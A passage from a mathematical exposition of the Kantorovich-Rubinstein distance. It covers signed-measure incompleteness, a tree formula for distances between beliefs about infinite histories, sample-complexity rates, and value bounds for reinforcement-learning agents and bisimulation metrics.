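Consider pairs of points at distances 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on: 3/4 and 1/2, then 3/8 and 1/4, then 3/16 and 1/8. The nth pair, counting from n = 2, is 3/2ⁿ and 2/2ⁿ, at distance 2^(−n). Let

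s_N = Σ (δ_{3/2ⁿ} − δ_{2/2ⁿ}), for n from 2 to N.

The nth term adds one unit of positive mass and one unit of negative mass, but its KR norm is only 2^(−n). The norms of the terms after the Nth add up to at most 2^(−N), so the sequence of partial sums is Cauchy.

Suppose the sequence s_N had a limit m. The integral of every Lipschitz function under s_N would then converge to its integral under m. Take a tent function of height 1 centred at 3/2ⁿ, narrow enough to be zero at all the other points in the sum. Its integral under s_N is 1 for every N ≥ n, so its integral under m is also 1. As the tent narrows, this integral tends to m's mass at 3/2ⁿ, so that mass is 1. By the same argument, m has mass 1 at 3/2ⁿ and mass −1 at 2/2ⁿ for every n. A signed measure of finite size cannot have infinitely many such points, so no limit exists.

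If the pairs shared endpoints, as in (1/2, 0), (3/4, 1/2), (7/8, 3/4) and so on, the inner terms would cancel and the sums would converge to δ₁ − δ₀.

Weak convergence fails for s_N as well. A continuous function can equal 1/n at each point 3/2ⁿ and zero at each point 2/2ⁿ and at 0. Its integral under s_N is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which grows without bound as N increases.

Terjék shows that the signed measures are incomplete under the KR norm on every infinite compact space, not only the interval. Gladbach, Kopfer and colleagues (2021) use essentially the same argument in *Homogenisation of Dynamical Optimal Transport on Periodic Graphs*. The signed measures are complete if we use their size as the norm. By a theorem of Banach, if they were also complete under the KR norm, the size would be at most some constant times the KR norm. But an infinite compact space contains distinct points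 arbitrarily close together, and the difference between their point masses has size 2 but an arbitrarily small KR norm, so no such constant exists.

We can add the missing limits, but they are not measures. For example, the limit of s_N assigns to each Lipschitz function f the sum over n of the differences f(3/2ⁿ) − f(2/2ⁿ). This sum converges because the differences are at most a constant times 2^(−n) in absolute value. For signed measures with total zero, Rosendal identifies the completed space as the Arens–Eells space. Its continuous linear functionals are the Lipschitz functions, up to additive constants.

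### Where the KR norm and weak convergence agree

Neither problem arises for non-negative measures. If non-negative measures μₙ converge to μ in the KR norm, testing against the constant function 1 shows that their totals converge too. The totals are therefore bounded, and the approximation argument works as it does for beliefs. Afonin and Bogachev prove that the KR norm gives exactly the weak topology on non-negative measures, meaning the same open sets as well as the same convergent sequences. *Measure Differential Equation with a Nonlinear Growth/Decay Term* (2021) relies on the fact that the non-negative measures on ordinary n-dimensional space are also complete in this norm.

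Afonin and Bogachev also prove agreement for uniformly tight sets of signed measures whose sizes are below a common limit. A set is uniformly tight if for every ε > 0 there is a compact subset of X outside which every measure in the set has size less than ε. On a compact space, tightness holds automatically, so only the size limit matters. Both counterexamples above violate that limit, with sizes 2n and 2(N − 1). *Local well-posedness for a novel nonlocal model for cell-cell adhesion* (2024) cites the result for measures of bounded size on a compact region. Afonin and Bogachev also show that a bounded, uniformly tight set has compact closure in the KR norm, so every Cauchy sequence in such a set has a limit.

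On the space of all signed measures, neither topology is stronger than the other. The sequence mₙ converges in the KR norm but not weakly. On a compact space, every weakly convergent sequence also converges in the KR norm, because its measures have bounded sizes. The weak topology is still not stronger, because every weak neighbourhood of zero contains measures with arbitrarily large KR norm. Such a neighbourhood contains all signed measures whose integrals of finitely many continuous functions f₁, …, f_k are small enough. Given any k + 1 distinct points, requiring all k integrals to be zero gives k linear equations in k + 1 unknown weights, so there is a nonzero solution. Multiplying the resulting measure by a large number keeps the integrals at zero and makes its KR norm as large as we like.

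Afonin and Bogachev use this construction in the space of absolutely summable sequences, with the k + 1 points all at distance 2 from one another. They scale the weights so that each measure has size 1. The KR norm is also 1, because a test function can be 1 at the points with positive weight and −1 at those with negative weight. So limiting the size is not enough to make the topologies agree, and the theorem must also assume tightness.

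### A correction in infra-Bayesianism

Appel and Kosoy ran into this problem when they wrote up infra-Bayesianism. Their post on the basic theory of infradistributions originally included a definition based on the KR metric. They later deleted that definition, writing in a note that weak convergence was the right concept.

The problem arose because that post uses signed measures. It considers payoffs f with values in [0, 1] and represents an infradistribution by a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a signed measure and b is a number. The worst-case expectation of f is the greatest lower bound of m(f) + b over the set. Different sets can give the same worst-case expectation for every f, so Appel and Kosoy pick the largest one, which contains every pair that can be added without lowering any worst-case expectation. This brings in signed measures even if the original set had none. For example,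 the pair with m = −½δ_x and b = ½ has value ½(1 − f(x)), which is never negative. If we sum this pair with one already in the set, the result never has a lower value than the original pair, so the largest set contains it too.

The theory requires its sets to be closed, and which sets are closed depends on the topology. The signed measures under which √x has integral 1 form a closed set in the weak topology but not in the KR norm, where the set contains every mₙ but not their limit, zero. The theory must also be able to recover a set from its worst-case expectations, which requires separating the set from each point outside it with a continuous linear functional. In the weak topology, these functionals are the integrals of continuous functions, which are the payoffs the theory uses, but in the KR norm they are only the integrals of Lipschitz functions, as Terjék proves.

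The sequel to that post explains that the correction was needed because the KR distance captures the weak topology on non-negative measures but not on signed ones. It also removes the need for signed measures by allowing payoffs with any bounded values. If f(x) = 3, the extra pair above has value −1, so we can no longer add it freely. We can still freely add only pairs with zero measure and a non-negative constant. The sets then need only non-negative measures, and Appel and Kosoy return to the bounded KR distance, which they extend to infradistributions. They took a while to settle on this. When a reader asked why the theory needed signed measures, Appel recalled that they had changed their minds about three times over how to enlarge the sets.

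Credal sets contain only probability distributions, so the correction doesn't affect them.

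## The distance between beliefs about infinite histories

On the real line, the KR distance has an explicit formula because sand that moves from one side of a point to the other must cross that point. Histories branch like a tree, and sand that moves through a tree must cross its edges in the same way. For two beliefs μ and ν about histories, this leads to

W₁(μ, ν) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^n · TV(n + 1), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …,

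where TV(m) is the total variation distance between the two beliefs about the first m steps.

### Histories as the ends of a tree

The first m steps of a history are its opening of length m. The openings form a tree. Its root is the empty opening, and an edge joins each opening to every opening that extends it by one step. If each step has k possible action–observation pairs, there are k^m openings of length m. A history is an infinite path down from the root, and we can think of it as an end of the tree.

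We give each edge from depth n to depth n + 1 the length (γ^n − γ^(n+1))/2. The edges on any infinite path down from depth n then have total length γ^n/2, because all the other terms cancel. Two histories that first differ at step t share an opening of length t, so the route from one to the other climbs γ^t/2 to that opening and descends γ^t/2 on the other side. Its total length is γ^t, which is their distance in the history metric.

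Let μ(w) be the probability under μ that a history begins with the opening w. The edge above w separates the histories that begin with w from all the others, so every plan must carry at least |μ(w) − ν(w)| of probability across it. The cost of a plan is therefore at least the sum, over all edges, of the edge's length times this difference. For the openings of length n + 1, the differences sum to 2·TV(n + 1). The 2 cancels the half in the edge length, and summing over all depths gives the right-hand side of the formula.

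To show that some plan achieves this cost, suppose first that histories end after N steps. For each complete history, leave in place the probability that both beliefs give it, so that any remainder belongs to only one belief. Then, within each opening of length N − 1, pair as much of the remaining μ-probability as possible with remaining ν-probability. Do the same within each opening of length N − 2, and so on up to the root. Once the pairing within an opening w is finished, the unpaired probability there belongs to only one belief, so exactly |μ(w) − ν(w)| crosses the edge above w.

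For infinite histories, we apply this plan to the openings of length N and pair the later steps arbitrarily. Histories with the same first N steps are at most γ^N apart, so the average distance between paired histories exceeds the lower bound by at most γ^N. This excess goes to zero as N grows, which proves the formula. The pairing rule does not depend on γ, so a plan built this way is equally good for every γ.

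The tree also provides a best test function. For each opening w of a history h, take the length of the edge above w, with a plus sign if μ(w) > ν(w), a minus sign if μ(w) < ν(w), and zero if they are equal. Let f(h) be the sum of these terms. Two histories that separate at step t have the same terms up to that point, and the later terms of each have a sum between −γ^t/2 and γ^t/2. The values of f therefore differ by at most γ^t, so f is 1-Lipschitz. Its expectations under μ and ν differ by the expected distance between the histories paired by the plan above.

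### The published versions

*A geometric study of Wasserstein spaces* (Kloeckner, 2013) proves the formula for every compact ultrametric space. In an ultrametric space, the distance from x to z is never more than the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. Histories have this property because if x and z both agree with y for the first t steps, they agree with each other for those steps. Kloeckner represents any compact ultrametric space as the ends of a tree and calculates the distance between beliefs from the probabilities of the tree's branches. The spaces of histories with k symbols per step are his "regular ultrametric spaces", with a parameter q equal to 1/γ.

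The formula for trees in general is older. Mathey-Prevot and Valette (2021), in *Wasserstein distance and metric trees*, trace it to a 2002 computer science paper by Charikar, which covers measures on the leaves, and to later work in biomathematics by Evans and Matsen. They give two new proofs, one of which is an algorithm that first moves surplus probability up towards the root and then down into the branches that have too little. *Tree-Sliced Variants of Wasserstein Distances* (2019) credits Lozupone and co-authors with first observing the formula. Their UniFrac method compares communities of microbes by the microbes' places on an evolutionary tree.

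A labelled Markov chain moves at random among finitely many hidden states, and an observer sees only the label of each state. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (Banse, Abate and Jungers, 2025) proves that, with m possible labels, the KR distance between the infinite label sequences of two chains is a discounted sum of total variation distances, Σ ((m − 1)/m^i) · TV(i), summed from i = 1. This is the formula above with γ = 1/m. *Towards Trace Metrics via Functor Lifting* (2015) gave a similar discounted sum for finite words.

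### A discounted average over time

The weights (1 − γ)γ^n add up to 1, so the KR distance is a weighted average of TV(1), TV(2), TV(3) and so on. TV(k) measures how well someone who has seen k steps can tell the two beliefs apart.

We can turn this into a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose μ or ν, draws a history from the chosen belief, and reveals it one step at a time, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. Once the referee stops, a player guesses which belief produced the history. After m steps, the best guess is right with probability ½ + ½·TV(m). Averaged over the stopping time, this probability is ½ + ½·W₁(μ, ν). A distance of 0 means the player can do no better than chance, and a distance of 1 means the first step always reveals which belief was chosen.

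TV(m) never decreases as m grows, because every event about the first m steps is also an event about the first m + 1. It approaches the total variation distance between the two beliefs about whole histories, so the KR distance is never larger than that total variation distance. For a fixed pair of beliefs, the KR distance tends to this limit as γ approaches 1, because the referee then lets the game run longer and longer. As γ approaches 0, the KR distance tends to TV(1), which depends only on beliefs about the first step.

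### Worked examples

Suppose two beliefs agree about the first T steps and then separate completely. For instance, a lamp is always on at step T under one belief and always off under the other. TV(m) is 0 for m ≤ T and 1 afterwards, so

W₁ = (1 − γ)(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = γ^T.

For γ = 0.99 and T = 1000, this is about 0.00004, although the total variation distance between the beliefs is 1. The calculation holds however random the steps before and after T are, so it extends the earlier one for two fixed histories.

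If the beliefs separate only partly, so that TV(m) jumps from 0 to δ after T steps and stays there, the distance is δ·γ^T. A 1% chance of a visible difference at step 0 therefore counts as much as a certain difference at step T when γ^T = 0.01. For γ = 0.99, T is about 458.

The formula also reproduces the earlier distance between a fair coin and a fixed sequence, such as one that is always heads. The fair coin matches the first m terms with probability 1/2^m, so TV(m) = 1 − 1/2^m and

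W₁ = 1 − (1 − γ) · Σ γ^n/2^(n+1) = 1 − (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) = 1/(2 − γ).

A fair coin is harder to tell from one that lands heads with probability 0.6. After one toss, the best event to check is "heads", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. After two it is "both heads", with probabilities 0.36 and 0.25, and after three it is "at least two heads", with probabilities 0.648 and 0.5. The values of TV(m) begin

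0.100, 0.110, 0.148, 0.163, 0.183, …

For γ = 0.5 the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first five terms add up to about 0.112 and the rest contribute less than 0.007, so the distance is about 0.12. In the guessing game, the player is right about 56% of the time.

Over infinite histories, however, the total variation distance between the two coins is 1. By the law of large numbers, the event "the long-run frequency of heads is 0.6" has probability 1 for one coin and 0 for the other. The same holds for any two coins with different biases, even 0.5 and 0.500001. But the KR distance between them is small when the biases are close. Two coins with biases p and p′ can be coupled so that each toss differs with probability |p − p′|, so TV(m) is at most m·|p − p′| and the KR distance is at most |p − p′|/(1 − γ).

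The table shows how these distances depend on γ. The total variation distance over infinite histories is 1 in every row.

| Pair of beliefs | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree for 10 steps, then separate completely | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Agree for 1,000 steps, then separate completely | about 10^−301 | about 10^−46 | 0.00004 |
| Fair coin and a coin that always lands heads | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
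| Fair coin and a coin with probability 0.6 of heads | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

### What the choice of γ changes

The choice of γ determines how quickly the weight on later steps shrinks. The steps after the first m have total weight γ^m. The first step alone carries half the weight when γ = 0.5, whereas it takes 69 steps to reach half when γ = 0.99.

As before, changing γ can reverse comparisons. In the table, the beliefs that separate after ten steps are closer to each other than the fair coin is to the 0.6 coin when γ = 0.5, but farther apart when γ = 0.9. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one value of γ. Banse and colleagues call the base of their metric arbitrary. They used 2 in earlier work and switched to the number of labels because it shortens the formulas.

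As shown earlier, γ does not affect which sequences of beliefs converge. The formula adds an upper bound to the earlier lower bound from events fixed by the first m steps:

γ^(m−1) · TV(m) ≤ W₁ ≤ TV(m) + γ^m, for every m.

The upper bound holds because the first m terms of the sum add up to at most TV(m) and the rest add up to at most γ^m. So the KR distance tends to zero exactly when TV(m) tends to zero for every m, a condition that does not depend on γ.

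The speed of convergence does depend on γ. Two histories at distance 0.5^t for γ = 0.5 are at distance 0.9^t for γ = 0.9, and 0.9^t = (0.5^t)^0.152. Since x^0.152 is a concave function of x, the average of the powers is at most the power of the average, so the KR distance for γ = 0.9 is at most the KR distance for γ = 0.5 raised to the power 0.152. Beliefs that agree up to some time and then separate completely attain this bound. A distance of 0.001 for γ = 0.5 can therefore correspond to a distance as large as 0.35 for γ = 0.9, as in the first row of the table.

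### Computing the distance

Stopping the sum after N terms gives an error of at most γ^N. To get within 0.01, we need 7 terms for γ = 0.5 and 459 for γ = 0.99. Each term can take a lot of computation, because TV(m) compares the probabilities of k^m openings. The calculation is easy for independent coin tosses, where only the number of heads matters, but most processes have no such shortcut.

Banse and colleagues prove that computing the distance exactly between two labelled Markov chains is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Computing their approximation, which cuts off the sum, is also #P-hard.

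Computing the distance is still manageable for short horizons. In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2024) use it to build simple models of complicated systems from observed outputs. They start with a coarse division of the system's states into blocks, try splitting each block in turn, and keep the split that changes the model most, as measured by the KR distance. They compute the distance with a recursive algorithm that uses the tree, instead of solving a much larger linear programme over all pairs of sequences.

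### Estimating a belief from sampled histories

Suppose we don't know μ but can draw n independent histories from it, for example by running a simulator n times under a fixed policy. The empirical belief gives probability 1/n to each sampled history. If μ gives every history probability zero, as it does for an infinite sequence of fair coin flips, the empirical belief is at total variation distance 1 from μ however large n is. But its KR distance from μ tends to zero as n grows, and the formula gives the rate.

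We first ask how well the sample estimates the probabilities of openings of length m. The number of sampled histories that begin with w has a binomial distribution, so the expected error in the probability of w is at most √(μ(w)/n). The probabilities μ(w) add up to 1 over k^m openings, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the errors add up to at most √(k^m/n). Total variation is half this sum, which gives

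E[TV(m)] ≤ ½·√(k^m/n).

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, base their upper bounds on the same estimate. It is useful only while there are not many more openings than samples. For longer openings we use the fact that total variation is at most 1. Putting both bounds into the formula gives

E[W₁] ≤ (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(m−1) · min(1, ½·√(k^m/n)), summed from m = 1.

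As m increases, the terms at first change by a factor of γ√k per step. Once the minimum reaches 1, they shrink by a factor of γ per step. If γ√k is above 1, the terms rise and then fall, and the largest ones occur where k^m is about n, which means m is about log n/log k. At that depth,

γ^m = n^(−1/D), where D = log k / log(1/γ).

The terms on either side fall off geometrically, so the sum is at most a constant times n^(−1/D). For k = 4 and γ = 0.9, the constant can be 1.25.

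The number D is the dimension of the space of histories. To describe histories γ times more finely, we need one more step and therefore k times as many openings. So the number of pieces of diameter ε needed to cover the space grows like (1/ε)^D, as it does for a D-dimensional cube.

With k = 4 and γ = 0.9, D is about 13.2, so halving an error of order n^(−1/D) takes 2^D, or about 9,100, times as much data. If γ√k is below 1, D is below 2, the first terms dominate, and the error falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes only four times as much data. In the borderline case γ√k = 1, which for k = 4 means γ = 0.5, the argument gives an error of order (log n)/√n.

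### Why no method avoids the slow rate in the worst case

Suppose that, for every m, all k^m openings of length m are equally likely under μ. A sample of n histories contains at most n of these openings. The event "the opening is not in the sample" has probability at least 1 − n/k^m under μ and zero under the empirical belief, so TV(m) is at least 1 − n/k^m.

For k = 4, γ = 0.9 and a million histories, the formula gives a distance of at least 0.34, and the upper bound above gives an expected distance of at most 0.39. Halving the error would take around nine billion histories. Giving the sampled histories unequal weights wouldn't help, since the lower bound applies to any belief concentrated on a million histories. Weed and Bach prove a similar lower bound for general metric spaces and remark that plain random samples match it surprisingly often.

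An estimator can also assign probability to histories outside the sample, though. In this example, guessing that all openings are equally likely would give no error. A worst-case lower bound must therefore consider every possible method on the belief that is hardest for that method. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, prove such a bound for any metric space that contains many well-separated points.

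To apply their result, we choose one history from each opening of length m. These k^m histories are at least γ^(m−1) apart. If k^m is about n and the histories have roughly equal probabilities, each appears about once in the sample. This is too little data to tell whether a particular history is slightly more or less likely than average. Some of the estimated weights will be wrong by a comparable proportion, and correcting them means moving probability a distance of at least γ^(m−1). So for any method, there is some belief for which the error is at least a constant times n^(−1/D). The constant in the theorem is only about 1/4,000, so the result establishes the exponent but doesn't give a useful error bound for a particular n.

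The exponent agrees with the known rates for ordinary space. For beliefs on a d-dimensional cube, Singh and Póczos list an error of order n^(−1/2) when d < 2, at most n^(−1/2)·log n when d = 2, and n^(−1/d) when d > 2. These cases correspond to γ√k < 1, γ√k = 1 and γ√k > 1. Estimating an arbitrary belief about histories with four symbols and γ = 0.9 is thus about as hard as estimating one on a 13-dimensional cube.

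General theorems give the right exponent for histories but can have much larger constants. *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard and Le Gouic, 2011) bounds the expected error on any space whose covering numbers grow like (1/ε)^D with D above 2. With the paper's stated constant, the bound for k = 4 and γ = 0.9 is about 28·n^(−1/D), compared with 1.25·n^(−1/D) from the tree formula. For a million histories, the paper's bound is almost 10, which is uninformative because the distance between two beliefs about histories is at most 1.

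The tree formula is useful on other spaces too. Weed and Bach divide a space into nested pieces, which form a tree, and bound the KR distance from above by comparing the probabilities of the pieces at each level. The bound may not be exact because nearby points can lie in different pieces. *Sharp Convergence Rates of Empirical Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* (2025) builds an ultrametric tree over a general space and applies Kloeckner's formula to it. For beliefs on a countable ultrametric space, such as histories cut off at a fixed length, Tameling, Sommerfeld and Munk's *Empirical optimal transport on countable metric spaces* (2017) derives an explicit limiting distribution for the suitably scaled empirical distance, not only a rate.

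### When fewer samples are enough

The relevant number of symbols is the number of ways a history can branch at each step. The bird with three levers and two possible observations has six action–observation pairs per step. With γ = 0.9, D is about 17, and halving the worst-case error takes about 130,000 times as much data. If the bird follows a known deterministic policy, the past determines its next action, so histories can branch only on the two observations. D then falls to about 6.6, and halving the error takes about 96 times as much data.

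A smaller γ also improves the rate, but only because it gives less weight to the steps that are hard to estimate. With four symbols per step, a million histories give an expected error of at most 0.006 for γ = 0.5 but can leave an error of 0.34 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, D is about 138, and halving the worst-case error takes more than 10^41 times the data.

Some beliefs are much easier to estimate than the worst case. Suppose only s openings of length T have positive probability, and anything can happen afterwards. The earlier estimate then gives E[TV(m)] ≤ ½·√(s/n) for every m up to T, so

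E[W₁] ≤ ½·√(s/n) + γ^T.

With ten possible openings of length 50 and γ = 0.9, the expected error from a thousand sampled histories is at most about 0.055. The error falls quickly until it is close to γ^T, and reducing it further depends on the hard-to-predict steps after T. Weed and Bach find the same pattern for beliefs concentrated in a few small clusters. The error falls like 1/√n while the clusters look like single points, then more slowly once the sample is large enough for their internal structure to matter.

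Assumptions about μ can help even more. If we know that a history consists of independent tosses of one coin, we only have to estimate the coin's bias. After 10,000 tosses, the expected error in the bias is at most 0.005, so by the earlier bound for two coins, the expected KR distance is at most 0.05 for γ = 0.9. All of these tosses can come from a single history, because under this assumption each toss is evidence about the same bias. An agent that lives through only one history cannot draw independent histories, so it needs some assumption that connects its past to its future.

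## What closeness guarantees about decisions and what it does not

A belief estimated from data is useful to an agent if the policies that do well under it also do well in the world. When the payoff is a discounted sum of rewards, the KR distance gives such a guarantee.

Suppose the agent gets a reward r_n between 0 and 1 at each step n, which may depend on everything that has happened up to and including that step. Its payoff from a history h is

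u(h) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^n r_n, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ keeps the payoff between 0 and 1. If two histories first differ at step t, their rewards agree before step t and differ by at most 1 at each step from t on. Their payoffs therefore differ by at most (1 − γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t, which is the distance between the histories. So the payoff u is 1-Lipschitz in the history metric with the same γ.

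Write e^π for the belief about histories that an environment e and a policy π yield together, and V(e, π) for the expected payoff under it. The easy half of the duality theorem gives

|V(e, π) − V(e′, π)| ≤ W₁(e^π, e′^π).

Some choice of rewards always makes this an equality. Let r_n be 1 if e^π gives the first n + 1 steps a higher probability than e′^π does, and 0 otherwise. The expected values of r_n then differ by exactly TV(n + 1), so the expected payoffs differ by exactly W₁, by the tree formula. The KR distance on histories is therefore the largest difference in value that any assignment of rewards can produce.

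### The distance between environments

The bound compares one policy in two environments. To compare the best policies, we need a distance that covers every policy:

D(e, e′) = sup W₁(e^π, e′^π), over all policies π.

Suppose π is optimal for e and σ is optimal for e′. Then

V(e′, π) ≥ V(e, π) − D ≥ V(e, σ) − D ≥ V(e′, σ) − 2D.

The first and last steps use the value bound, and the middle one holds because π is at least as good as σ in e. An agent that plans for e but acts in e′ therefore loses at most 2D compared with the best it could have done.

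The factor of two is necessary. Suppose the agent's first choice between two levers determines whether it gets a reward of 1 at every step or no reward. In e, both levers succeed with probability 0.50. In e′, lever 1 succeeds with probability 0.49 and lever 2 with probability 0.51. Then D = 0.01. Choosing lever 1 is optimal in e, but in e′ its value is 0.02, or 2D, below the optimum.

The supremum over policies also matters. If lever 3 never yields seeds in e and always does in e′, a policy that never touches lever 3 can yield the same belief in both. An agent following that policy then predicts perfectly but may miss most of the available reward. Checking deterministic policies is enough, because a randomised policy yields a mixture of the beliefs that deterministic ones yield, and mixing two pairs of beliefs in the same proportions gives two beliefs no farther apart than the farther pair.

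We can bound D by bounding the one-step errors. Suppose that, after any past and any action, the two environments' distributions over the next observation differ by at most ε in total variation. Then we can couple the histories so that they separate at each step with probability at most ε. So TV(m) is at most mε, and the tree formula gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, D is at most 0.01 and the loss is at most 0.02.

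Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, split the loss into the same two parts: the error in valuing the chosen policy and the difference between the two optimal values. They study Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The states can lie in any complete separable metric space, and the model's error is the largest KR distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions. If the model has the right rewards and this error is w, the optimal discounted total differs by at most L·w·γ/(1 − γ), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the optimal total as a function of the state. To ensure that L is finite, they need an assumption about the dynamics, for example that one step never multiplies the distance between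 two states by 1/γ or more. The history metric needs no such assumption because it already discounts later differences.

### Bisimulation metrics

D counts every difference in what the agent observes, even one that has no effect on its rewards. If two environments differ only in the colour of a wall that the agent sees at step 0, then D = 1. Bisimulation metrics ignore such differences because they compare the states of an MDP by the rewards that can follow from them.

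Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is too strict to be useful with estimated probabilities, since a tiny error makes bisimilar states count as different. They replace it with a distance d that solves

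d(s, s′) = max over a of [(1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a))].

Here P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state, and W_d is the least transport cost when moving a unit of probability from one state to another costs the distance d between them. The unknown d appears on both sides, so we solve the equation by iteration, starting from d = 0. The first round gives the differences in immediate reward, and each later round takes one more future step into account. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves that every round multiplies the gap between two candidate solutions by at most γ, so there is only one solution.

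For instance, suppose state v gives a reward of 1 at every step, state u gives 0 at every step, and both continue forever without changing state. The equation gives d(u, v) = (1 − γ) + γ·d(u, v), so d(u, v) = 1. If states s and t give no reward but lead to v with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 respectively, and otherwise to u, then d(s, t) = 0.01γ, so they are close even though they are not bisimilar.

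The optimal values of two states, normalised as before, differ by at most d(s, s′). We can prove this by induction on the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the bound holds for n steps, the n-step value function is 1-Lipschitz with respect to d. Its expectations after the same action in s and s′ then differ by at most W_d, by the easy half of duality. Adding the difference in immediate rewards gives the right-hand side of the equation, so the bound also holds for n + 1 steps.

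Ferns and colleagues' algorithm solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states in each round, which is slow when there are many states. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) recasts the metrics as optimal transport distances between whole processes to obtain faster methods. *Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality beyond Hausdorff and Kantorovich* (Wild, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) treats such recursive distances for many types of system. Duality is useful in that setting because it can supply a logical formula certifying that two states behave differently.

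Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the metric to states of two different MDPs, which may have different actions. They match each action in either state with the closest action in the other, and take the worst of these matches. An agent can then reuse a policy from one MDP in another by looking up a similar state and taking the action that best matches the policy's choice there. If the matched states are at most δ apart and the policy was optimal in the first MDP, the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 200δ. The bound is this large because the agent looks up a new match at every step, and each match can add error.

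### Which preferences are Lipschitz

The value bound assumes that the agent's payoff is Lipschitz. Ok and Weaver's condition, from the section on duality, characterises such agents by their choices. If an agent strictly prefers p to q, that strict preference must still hold after a fraction λ < K/(K + W₁(p′, q′)) of p is replaced with p′ and the same fraction of q is replaced with q′.

The formula comes from an argument about compensation. Let K be a distance such that, when p′ and q′ are closer than K, an even chance of getting q′ instead of p′ never makes up for getting q instead of p. Ok and Weaver assume that this scales with distance. If p′ and q′ are less than 2K apart, getting q′ instead of p′ with probability 1/3 is not enough compensation either, because p and q are then twice as likely as p′ and q′. In general, if p′ and q′ are less than aK apart, this probability, λ, must be at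 least 1/(1 + a) to reverse the preference. Ok and Weaver acknowledge that nobody can test a continuity axiom of this kind in real life, since K could be smaller than any difference an experimenter tries.

Some rankings defined by discontinuous tests still meet the condition. One lottery over money stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, its probability of exceeding that threshold is at least as high. Each threshold is a discontinuous test, but Ok and Weaver show that steep ramps define the same ranking, and ramps are Lipschitz. The substitution works because the ranking is incomplete and uses all the thresholds at once. An agent that cares about only one threshold has a complete ranking and violates the condition.

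### Agents that discount more slowly than the metric

Suppose the agent discounts by β, but we measure distance with a smaller γ. Two beliefs that agree for T steps and then separate completely are at distance γ^T, but their values can differ by β^T. The ratio (β/γ)^T goes to infinity as T grows, so no constant multiple of the distance bounds the difference in value.

A weaker bound remains. The agent's payoff is 1-Lipschitz in the history metric for β, and the previous section showed that the KR distance for β is at most a power of the one for γ. Hence

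|difference in value| ≤ W₁^a, where a = log β / log γ.

For β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, a is about 0.095. A distance of 0.001 allows a difference in value of up to 0.52. To guarantee a difference below 0.01, the distance must be no more than about 10^−21. We can avoid such a weak guarantee by choosing γ at least as large as β, but a larger γ makes beliefs much harder to estimate, as we saw.

An agent that cares about its long-run average reward doesn't discount, so no γ is large enough. If two environments agree until step T, and then one gives a reward of 1 at every step while the other gives 0, their long-run averages differ by 1, however large T is. Zhou and colleagues obtain bounds for long-run average costs, but they compare next-state distributions in every state without discounting, so a switch at step one billion counts as much as a switch at step one. One version of their result also requires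 that each step has some fixed positive probability of drawing the next state from a distribution that doesn't depend on the current state or action. This limits how long the effects of any error last.

### Payoffs that depend on whether something ever happens

Suppose the agent can start a machine or leave it off. Leaving it off is worth 0.9. Starting it is worth 1 if it never breaks down and 0 if it ever does. In environment e the machine never breaks down, and in e′ it breaks down at step T. D(e, e′) is γ^T, which approaches 0 as T grows. The optimal policy for e is to start the machine, but in e′ this is worth 0.9 less than leaving it off, however large T is.

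The payoff is discontinuous, so the value bound doesn't apply. "No breakdown ever" is a closed event, which can gain probability in a limit but not lose it. The limit of a sequence of environments can therefore look safer than the environments in the sequence, but not more dangerous.

Such an agent also violates Ok and Weaver's condition. Let p be a 40% chance of a breakdown at step 0 and q a 60% chance, with no breakdown otherwise. The agent prefers p. If we replace half of p with a certain breakdown at step T, and half of q with no breakdown ever, the chance of a breakdown becomes 70% for p and 30% for q, which reverses the preference. The two replacements are only γ^T apart, so no K > 0 works for every T.

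These payoffs are also hard to learn. If a machine breaks down with probability 10^−6 at each step, the earlier bound on one-step errors puts it within 0.0001 of a perfect machine for γ = 0.99. But the first machine is certain to break down eventually, and no fixed number of observations can rule out an even smaller breakdown rate.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every payoff that is continuous in the history metric is learnable. A payoff is learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and on the numbers of states and actions. We saw earlier that a continuous payoff is within any chosen ε of one that depends only on the first H steps, for some H. The learner can therefore apply a known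 algorithm to that simpler payoff.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a goal to be learnable. Still, Yang and colleagues had shown earlier that infinite-horizon goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", are not learnable. Researchers often replace these goals with discounted versions. Yang and colleagues prove that one widely used type is learnable for any fixed discount factors, but its optimal policies match those for the original goal only in a limit that no actual choice of factors reaches.

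### Beliefs after an update

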